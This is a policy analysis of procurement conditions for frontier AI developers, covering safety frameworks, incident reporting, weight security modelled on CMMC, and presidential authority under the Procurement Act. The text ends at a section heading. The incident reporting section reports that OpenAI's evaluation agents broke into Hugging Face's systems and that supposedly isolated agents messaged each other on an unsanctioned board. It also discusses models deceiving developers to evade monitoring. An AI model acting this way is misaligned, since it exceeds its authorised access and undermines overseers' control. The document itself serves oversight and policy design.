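From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the state's framework rules, which include following their own framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. An agency could ask bidders for the audit report, ideally without the redactions the state allows in the public version. Like any audit against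 a company's own policies, the report would not show whether the developer's promises were good enough.

Developers that sell in the European Union have a similar duty. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. To read that version, an American agency would need a contract term requiring a copy.

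All three states can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and New York and Illinois raise it to $3 million for repeat violations. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the threat of losing a large federal contract would add a lot to the deterrent. But requiring developers to follow their frameworks also encourages them to make few or vague commitments, which are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

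### How the published frameworks score

To measure how much developers have promised, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The gap between the median and the best existing practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and a company matching those practices would have scored 75%.

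Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on unmeasurable terms like "severe". Their plans for preventing loss of control over a model mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail.

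These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. The study compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice, using a benchmark from an earlier framework with which it shares an author. It also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more than it writes down. Unwritten practices matter less for contracts, since an agency could enforce only what the framework contains.

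The results would make a poor pass mark, because requiring a score of 20% would exclude at least half of these companies and requiring 40% would exclude them all. Agencies would do better to require a few specific commitments that at least one developer has already made, such as appointing a risk officer. Bidders would then find it hard to argue that those commitments were impractical.

### When a developer rewrites its framework

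Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Anthropic made the most prominent such change. Version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version was built around new documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

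If an agency had signed a contract in 2025 requiring Anthropic to follow its own framework, the contract's wording would determine whether Anthropic's rewrite of the framework was a breach.

- "The developer shall follow its published framework." There would be no breach, because version 3.0 became the published framework on the day it replaced the old one.
- "The developer shall follow the framework in force when this contract was signed." Anthropic could still rewrite its policy. It would be in breach only if it carried on developing a model when the old text required a pause, and the agency would have to show that the safeguards at that point were inadequate.
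- "The developer shall not weaken its framework during this contract." Dropping the pledge would probably be a breach. Anthropic could reply that the new reports made the policy stronger overall, and a contracting officer with no background in AI safety would have to decide.

State law would not have prevented the change. In California, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't limit how much the developer can weaken it. An agency using the first wording could therefore lose the commitment it cared about most and learn about it up to a month later.

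There is a reasonable case for what Anthropic did, since a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. A federal condition that bound every bidder equally would weaken that argument, though not for rivals that don't sell to the government. Freezing the framework's text would also force a developer with contracts from several years to follow several versions at once, and to keep safeguards that had turned out to be useless.

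### A sample clause and its loopholes

The best option is probably to let developers change their frameworks but give the agency a say when they loosen one. A short clause might read:

> (a) The developer shall publish a safety framework and follow it for every frontier model it trains, whether or not it sells that model to the government.
>
> (b) The framework shall state the capability levels at which the developer will apply safeguards, the tests it will use to detect those levels, and the safeguards for each level.
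>
> (c) The developer shall give the contracting officer 30 days' notice before removing or loosening any level, test or safeguard. Until the contracting officer accepts the change, the earlier text continues to apply under this contract.

A developer could get around paragraph (b) by promising safeguards when a model poses "severe risk in our judgment". That wording sets a risk level, but nobody outside the company could tell whether a model had reached it. The clause should require levels that an independent evaluator could apply.

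A framework can also permit the developer to skip a safeguard when a competitor has released a similar model, so a developer that does this still complies with its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. Banning every exception would be too rigid, but the clause could require the developer to report and explain each use of an exception.

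Paragraph (c) lets the developer decide which changes loosen the framework. A developer that rewrites the whole document can claim that the new version is stricter on balance. Requiring notice of every change, with the old and new texts side by side, would solve this but add some paperwork.

Officials with the power to accept changes could refuse a sensible update or accept a weaker framework in exchange for something else. The same problem arises when a tester is in dispute with the developer. Contracting officers also lack the expertise to judge most changes, and CAISI, which could advise them, has a small staff. An agency worried about this could require only notice of changes and keep the right to end the contract if it disliked one.

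Paragraph (a) is a condition on the developer, so it would be harder to justify under purchasing law than a condition on the product. But limiting it to the model being offered would leave out the developer's most capable unreleased systems, which are the main reason for having a framework.

### What counts as a reportable incident

An incident clause needs to define a reportable incident, set a reporting deadline, specify who receives the report and protect whoever makes it. Existing rules differ most on what counts as a reportable incident.

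The three states use nearly the same one. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
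- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under the first item, a developer would have no duty to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the world's most capable model unless someone was hurt. Three of the four items apply only after harm has occurred, so the definition misses most of the warnings that would help officials prevent harm.

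Federal contract rules cover thefts that hurt nobody, but they concern information security, not model behavior. The Defense Department's long-standing cyber clause requires contractors to report incidents that affect protected defense information, or the systems that hold it, within 72 hours of discovery. GSA's March 2026 draft clause set the same deadline for "any confirmed or suspected incident". It used the federal information security statute's definition of an incident, which covers threats to information and information systems generally. According to Legal 500, the final clause covers only incidents that affect government data in a language model.

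### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's August report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Officials would want to hear about this kind of event, but most of the rules do not clearly cover it.

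The table shows how each rule would have applied if it had been in force in July and had covered OpenAI. The dates are based on the assumption that OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July.

| Rule | Deadline and recipient | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department cyber clause | 72 hours from discovery, to the Defense Department | Only if the incident affected protected defense information or OpenAI's systems holding it |
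| GSA draft, March 2026 | 72 hours from discovery, to CISA and the contracting officer, with daily updates | Arguably, by 23 July |
| GSA clause, September 2026 | 72 hours from discovery, on CISA's form, with daily updates | Only if the incident affected government data |
| California | 15 days from discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | Doubtful; if so, by 4 August |
| New York | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Doubtful; if so, by 23 July |
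| Illinois | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Doubtful; if so, by 23 July |

Of the three states' laws, only California's was in force. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, so only the deception part of its definition might apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, which could count as getting around the developer's controls. The exception for tests might not apply, because the evaluation was testing hacking, not deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it would have been the first to judge this. Outsiders would find it hard to learn what OpenAI decided, because California exempts these reports from its public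 records law.

The GSA draft would have been more useful, though not by design. Its broad definition of an incident includes violations of law, and breaking into another company's computers is usually illegal. But the draft was a contract term about AI sold to the government, and OpenAI could reasonably have replied that it didn't cover an internal evaluation.

Hugging Face, the victim, might have had its own federal reporting duties if the attack had reached government data it held. The federal clauses generally require the company that lost the data to report, even if another company's model took it.

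S. 5601, the Senate bill on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, comes closest to covering the breach. It would have required OpenAI to report the behavior within seven days of determining that it was material, but only if OpenAI did enough business with the Pentagon.

The breach also shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that run from discovery. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents, and such a deadline would not have started until then. A developer that monitors its agents poorly gets longer to report. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting by waiting for a full investigation, but a developer that doesn't monitor its agents won't learn those facts either. A contract could run the deadline from when the developer knew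 of the incident, or would have known with reasonable monitoring.

### A definition that would cover it

A contract clause could define reportable incidents without requiring that anyone was hurt:

> The developer shall report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that, during development, testing or use, (a) someone has accessed, copied or altered the weights of a frontier model without permission; (b) a frontier model has gained unauthorised access to a system the developer does not control; or (c) a frontier model has evaded the developer's monitoring or controls outside a test designed to provoke this.

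Paragraph (b) would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and the words "development, testing or use" would have prevented any argument that an evaluation doesn't count. The clause would still miss some serious events, such as a model helping a user make a weapon, unless drafters added an item on misuse.

It would also produce a lot of minor reports. A customer's coding agent that logs in to the wrong server would fall under paragraph (b), and developers run so many agents that officials might struggle to find the serious cases. Adding the word "material" would cut the volume but let the developer decide what matters, which is the weakness of S. 5601's seven-day rule. A better compromise would require immediate reports of incidents that affect someone outside the company and a quarterly summary of the rest. The state laws already set a similar quarterly schedule for summaries of risk assessments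 on internal use.

### Who receives the report and who is protected

A developer might sell to dozens of agencies. Sending a separate report to every contracting officer would waste time during an emergency, and most of them couldn't do much with it. CISA is a sensible first recipient for reports of a break-in or theft. It has less expertise in models that evade their developers' controls, so it should pass those reports to CAISI. Contracting officers need only enough detail to decide whether to suspend their agency's use of the model.

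Employees often know about incidents before managers report them. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against staff who tell authorities, including federal ones, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the state's law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it. But the ban on retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices strange behavior in a training run might not qualify. The January bill in New York has no whistleblower section.

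Federal law already protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contract clause could explicitly cover everyone who works on frontier models, including temporary staff, and name CISA and CAISI as places they can report to.

Developers also need some protection, because if they could lose contracts over an incident report, their lawyers would have a strong reason to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. A clause could allow the agency to end a contract over a late or misleading report, but not solely because the developer filed a prompt and accurate one. False statements to the government carry separate penalties.

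State and federal reports could also overlap. All three states allow developers to meet the state's incident reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates as equivalent or stricter. An incident clause in the FAR could qualify, since the FAR is a regulation, but a term in a single contract probably would not. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits, and developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

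California's law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal entity. The January bill in New York contains no such exception. If an agency barred a contractor from disclosing incidents under a confidentiality term, the contractor could argue that it no longer had to report them to California. A federal clause should therefore state that it does not affect the developer's duty to report to the states.

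## Security of model weights and the defense cybersecurity certification as a template

A security condition would require developers to make model weights harder to steal, whereas an incident report informs officials after a theft. Neither the state laws nor GSA's clause sets a minimum for how developers protect weights. The Defense Department sets minimum security standards for its contractors' computer systems and checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Congress has told the department to build its security rules for AI on schemes like CMMC where it can.

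### What a thief would get

A model's weights are files. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it to drop its refusals, and keep using it after the developer discovers the theft. Unauthorised use of a model on the developer's servers is less of a problem because the developer can cut it off. Training code and methods are also worth stealing, since a rival government could use them to build its own models.

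Developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their model weights. The main argument for a government requirement is that they will probably still spend less on security than the public would want, because if a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks, the victims would bear most of the damage.

The policy research organisation RAND proposed a scale for weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each of its five levels describes the attackers a developer could probably stop:

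1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. organised criminal groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
5. the same agencies' top-priority operations

RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

Developers' own statements give some indication of how well they protect model weights, though a stated aim is weaker evidence than an outside assessment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its security standard was meant to stop most criminal groups but did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company. That falls short of RAND's fourth level. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

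### How CMMC works

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) mostly checks whether contractors follow security rules that already bound them. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), since 2016 companies that hold non-public information from a federal contract have had to apply 15 basic measures, and the department has required 110 for more sensitive material. The department had mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied, and in 2019 its inspector general found that they did not apply the 110 measures consistently.

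The certification level a defense contractor needs depends on the kind of information it handles. Suppose a small machine shop makes brackets for a military aircraft. Its delivery schedule is "federal contract information", non-public information that the government provides, or a company generates for it, under a contract. The engineering drawings are probably "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), which is not secret but falls under a law, regulation or government-wide policy on safeguarding.

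| Level | Information | Security requirements | Assessor in the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | The 15 basic measures in the FAR | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 requirements from NIST's Special Publication 800-171 | The company itself or, for defense-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 aimed at persistent, well-resourced attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

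At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. If a company assessed at Level 2 misses the deadline, its status lapses.

The program office decides which level a contract needs, and the contracting officer states it in the solicitation. The machine shop must hold that status when the department awards the contract. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the scheme, also bars officers from extending a contract or exercising an option if the contractor lacks a current status. The requirement also applies to subcontractors at every tier that handle the information, such as the firm that heat-treats the brackets.

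A bidder can win a contract without meeting every requirement. At Level 2, a company that scores at least 80% can get conditional status if the rule allows it to postpone the missing items. It then has 180 days to complete them.

### Six years to a clause, eight months to a suspension

The department announced CMMC in 2019, and Congress required such a framework in the fiscal 2020 defense act. An interim rule took effect in November 2020 and drew about 750 comments. Contractors complained about complexity and cost, so a year later the department cut the five levels to three. It also announced that it would suspend its pilot, according to an earlier GAO report. The final program rule followed in October 2024. The purchasing rule that added the current clause to the DFARS took effect on 10 November 2025, six years after the announcement.

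The department planned four phases, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). Self-assessments came first. Outside certification at Level 2 was due on 10 November 2026, Level 3 certification in 2027, and full application in 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, suspended the second phase of CMMC before it began, along with all later milestones, and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. The department describes CMMC as "paused in Phase 1". Companies must still assess themselves and protect the information, and the government will carry out some assessments. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a class deviation of 3 September directed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from active solicitations and existing contracts. The department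 could therefore suspend the most demanding part of the program without completing a new rulemaking, even though the program had already been through two.

The department gave two main reasons for the suspension, cost and a shortage of assessors. Its own estimates for an assessment ran from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. In the announcement, it cited much higher figures from the Small Business Administration, $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that could assess itself. The higher figures probably include much more than the assessment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that the head of a five-person company told a House hearing on 18 November he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass.

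The 2024 rule estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need outside certification. It expected assessors to complete 135 certifications in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth, for a total of 7,512. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) put the number of companies facing phase two at about 80,000, presumably because that figure includes small firms, and reported that only 1% felt fully prepared. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. Four months later, the Pentagon's memorandum cited "severe shortages" of them, as quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026).

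Many contractors have continued their certification efforts despite the pause. In a summer survey by Redspin, which employs CMMC assessors, 78.2% of respondents either had outside certification at Level 2 or were still working toward CMMC certification, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. That figure combines the two groups, so it is unclear how many were already certified. Only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing phase-two requirements for their subcontractors. Apparently, large buyers can keep requiring a certificate for at least a few months after the government pauses its own requirement.

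The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A witness at the November hearing said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard. Her successor, Kirsten Davies, has been more critical, saying in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment checks only one point in time.

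### What section 1513 requires

Congress chose CMMC as a model for AI security a month after the program's first phase began. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to require contractors to follow the framework.

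U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers the finished AI system as well as its source code, weights, training data, methods and algorithms, and the software developers use to evaluate its trustworthiness. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, theft, supply chains, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Protection must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would create.

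For the most capable systems, the section comes close to what advocates of weight security want. The framework must prioritize the systems likely to interest the most capable attackers, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". No other enacted federal purchasing provision covered so far sets so high a standard for protecting a commercial developer's own property.

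Other parts of the section could weaken it. The Secretary must consider the costs and benefits of any requirement, including whether the security gained justifies slowing AI development and deployment. A developer could use this to argue for a softer rule. Where practicable, the requirements must also be "narrowly tailored" to what each contractor does with the technology. That is sensible, because a company that only stores a model needs different controls from one that trains it, but it gives companies more to dispute.

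The section sets no deadline for the framework or the DFARS change. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes that the department had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC began with a similar provision and took years to finish. The update goes to the congressional defense committees, and the section does not require the department to publish it.

The framework must extend existing schemes, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible". *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, interpreted this as endorsing CMMC as the natural platform for AI security and said the department was unlikely to abandon the program. The department has kept the program, but in July it called the current version "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand its supplier base quickly, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party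 Audit Requirements* (2026). If the department extended CMMC to AI today, developers would mostly assess themselves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

CMMC protects information that belongs to the government or that companies handle for it. A commercial model's weights fall into neither category, because the developer trained them for its own business. The definition of CUI expressly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an agency or anyone acting for one. An AI developer could therefore earn a Level 2 certificate for the few computers that hold its Pentagon documents while storing its weights on systems that were never assessed. Buyers could not treat that certificate as proof that the weights were secure.

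This difference also makes protecting weights more disruptive. A machine shop can keep its drawings on two computers in a locked room. An AI developer's researchers need to work with the weights every day, and the company needs copies on servers in many data centers to answer customers. Strict limits on access would slow the company's main work as well as its government work, while a rival that sold nothing to the Pentagon would face no such delay.

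The requirements are a poor match for the attackers. Levels 1 and 2 consist mainly of good basic practice, which would prevent careless mistakes and stop many criminals. But a foreign state that wants a frontier model can recruit an employee, find an unknown software flaw or break into a supplier. Only Level 3 is aimed at such attackers, and even its 24 extra requirements come from guidance on protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. Section 6601 of the same act directs the NSA to write more specific guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service. That guidance could supply the missing requirements if the department wrote them into contracts.

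Three years is also too long between assessments. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period and move the weights to new data centers. Davies's complaint that an assessment checks only one point in time therefore applies more strongly to a frontier developer than to a machine shop.

Yet the problems that stopped CMMC would hardly arise with model weights. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's roughly 200,000 suppliers, and most of the complaints came from them. A weight security requirement would cover perhaps five to ten developers and the cloud companies that host their models. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, even the Small Business Administration's figure of $593,800 is about 0.1% of that revenue, although real protection against states would cost far more than a certificate. The shortage of assessors would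 also matter less. By October 2024 the department's own assessment center had assessed 357 companies and other entities, so it could assess ten more if it could hire people who understood AI systems.

The suspension is therefore weak evidence that a security condition on frontier developers would fail. It is stronger evidence against tying that condition to CMMC, because developers' duties would then not take effect until a reform designed around small manufacturers was finished.

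### Which features transfer

| CMMC feature | Useful for model weights? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Yes | Set the level by how much harm a stolen model could do |
| Status required at award and during the contract | Yes | Cover each new model version |
| Annual affirmation | Yes | Add one whenever the developer moves weights to a new host |
| Outside assessment | Yes | Use government assessors, and include attempted thefts |
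| Fixed list of requirements | As a minimum | Update it as attackers change their methods |
| Conditional status at 80% | No | Require every critical control before award |
| Duties on subcontractors | Yes | Follow the weights, including to cloud hosts |

Certification levels transfer well to model weights because they match the strictness of the assessment to the stakes. Canada's new scheme for defense suppliers is similar, with self-assessment at the lowest level, accredited assessors in the middle and the defense ministry at the top, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026). For weights, though, the level should not depend on the contract. A frontier model that an agency uses only to summarise press releases would be just as dangerous if stolen. Section 1513 rightly ties protection to the risk from theft.

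Outside assessment is the feature most worth keeping, because self-assessment has had discouraging results. Contractors' scores under phase one have reached a record high, but contractors themselves doubt the scores (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). AI developers have the same temptation to score themselves generously, and outsiders would find inflated scores harder to notice.

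For a handful of developers, government assessors would be better than private firms. They can use classified knowledge of how foreign agencies work, and the developer does not pay them. Besides checking documents, they could plant a dummy file among the real weights and try to steal it. But a department in a dispute with a developer would get a close look at the developer's defenses, which Anthropic would have had good reason to fear this year. A drafter could let the developer ask for a team from another agency.

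Affirmations take little effort and give the named person who signs them a reason to ask questions first. They also expose the company to fraud claims. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes one such case, settled in November with two contractors. The 90-day certifications in S. 5601 would be more useful alongside CMMC-style requirements, because officials could compare the answers with a standard.

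Security rules for model weights should not include the defense certification's conditional status. Accepting an 80% score makes some sense when a small firm is slowly improving its general security, but a thief needs only one open route to the weights. The 180 days allowed for repairs could also outlast the period when the model is the best in the world and most worth stealing.

The purchasing rule in the Federal Register (2025) excludes awards made solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, so a condition copied from it might not cover an agency's purchase of ordinary chatbot subscriptions. Section 1513 has a different gap. It protects the AI systems that the department acquires and the components behind them, so the developer's newest unreleased model, probably the one a foreign agency wants most, is not covered until the Pentagon buys it. The same staff and data centers often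 handle both the purchased and the unreleased models, so some of the protection would spread. To guarantee that protection, a contract would have to cover every model at least as capable as the one on sale, which would make it a condition on the company rather than on the product.

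## Whether the executive branch can impose these conditions without a new law

Congress could remove most legal doubt about a safety condition by enacting it, as it partly did for the Pentagon in section 1513. Without a new law, a president who wanted the condition in every agency's contracts would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. The Act lets the President issue policies he considers necessary to carry it out, as long as they are consistent with it. Presidents have used it to regulate contractors' wages, sick leave and immigration checks, and federal appeals courts disagree about how much authority it gives the President.

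The legal case for a safety condition needs five premises:

1. The Procurement Act lets the President set purchasing policy that serves economy and efficiency.
2. The condition has a close enough link to those aims.
3. No other statute forbids it.
4. Officials followed the right procedure.
5. The Constitution permits it.

A challenger has to defeat only one of them. Suppose the President orders every agency to use these two conditions:

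- The testing condition: "The agency will buy a model only if its developer gave CAISI access to that model at least 30 days before release."
- The framework condition: "The contractor shall publish a safety framework and follow it for every frontier model it trains, whether or not it sells that model to the government."

A court could rule on these conditions only if someone sued. The five developers that already work with CAISI might not, but others could. States and trade associations brought many of the recent challenges to contractor rules, since states hold federal contracts themselves and associations represent companies that do.

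### Premise 1: the President's power over purchasing

The broad reading of the Act comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases, then ordered agencies to give contracts above $5 million only to companies that certified they were following the limits. Labor unions sued. The court upheld the program six to three, finding that Congress had given the President broad authority over management questions that affect the whole government. An order under the Act had to serve economy and efficiency, so the court asked whether the program had a "sufficiently close nexus" to those aims.

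Courts mostly accepted this approach for the next four decades. In an older opinion, the Department of Justice could claim that every court to consider the question had read the President's power broadly. That stopped being true after September 2021, when President Biden ordered contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19.

In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit focused on the words "carry out". The Act consists of well over a hundred provisions that give particular powers to GSA and the agencies. The court held that the President can tell those officials how to use the powers they have, but can't order them to go beyond the Act, "however useful such steps may appear". His policies must also follow the rules Congress put in the Act, including the one on open competition.

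The government had relied heavily on the Act's opening section, which declares that its purpose is an economical and efficient purchasing system. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) because a statement of purpose grants no power. An earlier panel in the same case had pointed out that Congress wrote about an efficient purchasing system, not efficient contractors. The court was also struck by the scale of the mandate, since about a fifth of American workers work for a federal contractor. The Fifth Circuit blocked the mandate under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

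The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden*, finding that the President was justified in concluding that vaccination would promote economy and efficiency in contracting (opinion published by FindLaw). The court later vacated its decision as moot, so it is not binding, though lawyers can still cite it as persuasive.

Biden's order for a $15 minimum wage on federal contracts split the courts again, and not along the same lines.

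| Case | Order | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (D.C. Circuit, 1979) | Wage and price limits | Upheld | Supreme Court declined to review |
| *Georgia v. President* (Eleventh, 2022) | Vaccination | Blocked | President ended the mandate |
| *Louisiana v. Biden* (Fifth, 2022) | Vaccination | Blocked | President ended the mandate |
| *Kentucky v. Biden* (Sixth, 2023) | Vaccination | Blocked | President ended the mandate |
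| *Mayes v. Biden* (Ninth, 2023) | Vaccination | Upheld | Court vacated its decision as moot |
| *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (Tenth, 2024) | Minimum wage | Court refused to block it | Supreme Court declined to review |
| *Nebraska v. Su* (Ninth, 2024) | Minimum wage | Beyond the President's power | Labor Department asked the court to vacate the ruling |
| *Texas v. Trump* (Fifth, February 2025) | Minimum wage | Upheld | Court vacated its decision as moot in March 2025 |

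In *Bradford*, brought by a river-rafting business that worked on federal land, the Tenth Circuit followed the D.C. Circuit's approach. The Fifth Circuit had blocked the vaccine mandate, but it held that the wage order promoted economy and efficiency by directing contracts to "sources that adequately compensate their workers" (quoted in 600 Camp, *Minimum Wage, On Stage*, 2025). Seven weeks later, the same judges vacated that opinion because President Trump had rescinded the order (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot*, 2025).

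The Ninth Circuit took the narrowest view, holding in *Nebraska v. Su* that the President can issue a policy only if it "carries out an operative provision" of the Act, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026). The law firm notes that these provisions generally control the government's own contracting procedures, not how contractors run their businesses.

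The Supreme Court has never ruled on the scope of the Procurement Act. The next test could come from Executive Order 14398, which President Trump signed in March 2026. The order relies on the Act to require contractors to agree not to engage in "racially discriminatory" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities. But court rulings on the order have so far been based on other questions.

Under the broad reading, the Act covers both safety conditions in principle. Under the narrow reading, the testing condition would still carry out provisions of the Act, which tell agencies to specify what they need and judge the quality of what suppliers offer. The President would be telling agencies to do that in a particular way. The closest provision for the framework condition is the rule that agencies award contracts only to responsible companies, but that rule mainly covers whether a company can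 perform the contract at hand and has little bearing on models the government isn't buying.

The narrow reading is a serious risk because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have their headquarters in states covered by the Ninth Circuit, and a company can generally sue a federal agency where the company is based. In March 2025, the Labor Department asked the Ninth Circuit to vacate *Nebraska v. Su*, according to Law360's *State of Nebraska, et al v. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, et al*, but Arnold & Porter still treated the decision as that court's position a year later.

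Pentagon purchases raise a further problem. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) points out that the main defense purchasing statute lacks the Procurement Act's language about an economical and efficient system, although presidents have applied Procurement Act orders to defense contracts anyway. The Pentagon would have less need of the Procurement Act, though, because Sections 1513 and 1533 give it its own basis for AI security and testing rules.

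### Premise 2: the link to economy and efficiency

Under *Kahn*, the link can be indirect. The D.C. Circuit expected the wage and price program to lower the cost of negotiated contracts directly. It also reasoned that if the program slowed inflation across the economy, the government would pay less in future. Agencies might sometimes have to turn down the lowest bidder, but the court thought savings elsewhere would more than make up for it. The court warned that its decision depended on likely savings and was not a "blank check".

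Later courts accepted even looser connections, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, an "attenuated link" can be enough. *A Missed Opportunity*, a student note in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that the *Kahn* test contains no inherent limit on presidential power. That criticism is reasonable here, because it is hard to think of a safety measure that could not eventually save the government some money.

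Officials could easily justify the testing condition as a way to make procurement more efficient. The D.C. Circuit has read efficiency to include quality and suitability as well as price. One CAISI test could also replace dozens of tests by agencies that lack the expertise, and it would reduce the chance that an agency has to drop a model in the middle of a contract.

The argument for the framework condition is closer to the inflation argument in *Kahn*. If a developer guards its unreleased models badly and someone steals one, the thief could use it against federal networks, and the government would pay for the damage. Careful developers would therefore save the government money even on models it never buys. A court that follows *Kahn* might accept this argument, although nobody can say how likely such a theft is or how much a framework reduces the risk. A court that follows the Sixth Circuit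 would probably see the condition as an attempt to improve how companies run themselves.

The government should put its evidence in writing before it acts. The White House budget office first justified the vaccine mandate in a single paragraph, then replaced that paragraph with a much longer statement. A safety order would need cost estimates and examples of failures that testing would have prevented. CAISI's completed evaluations would be a good first source.

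### Premise 3: conflicts with other statutes

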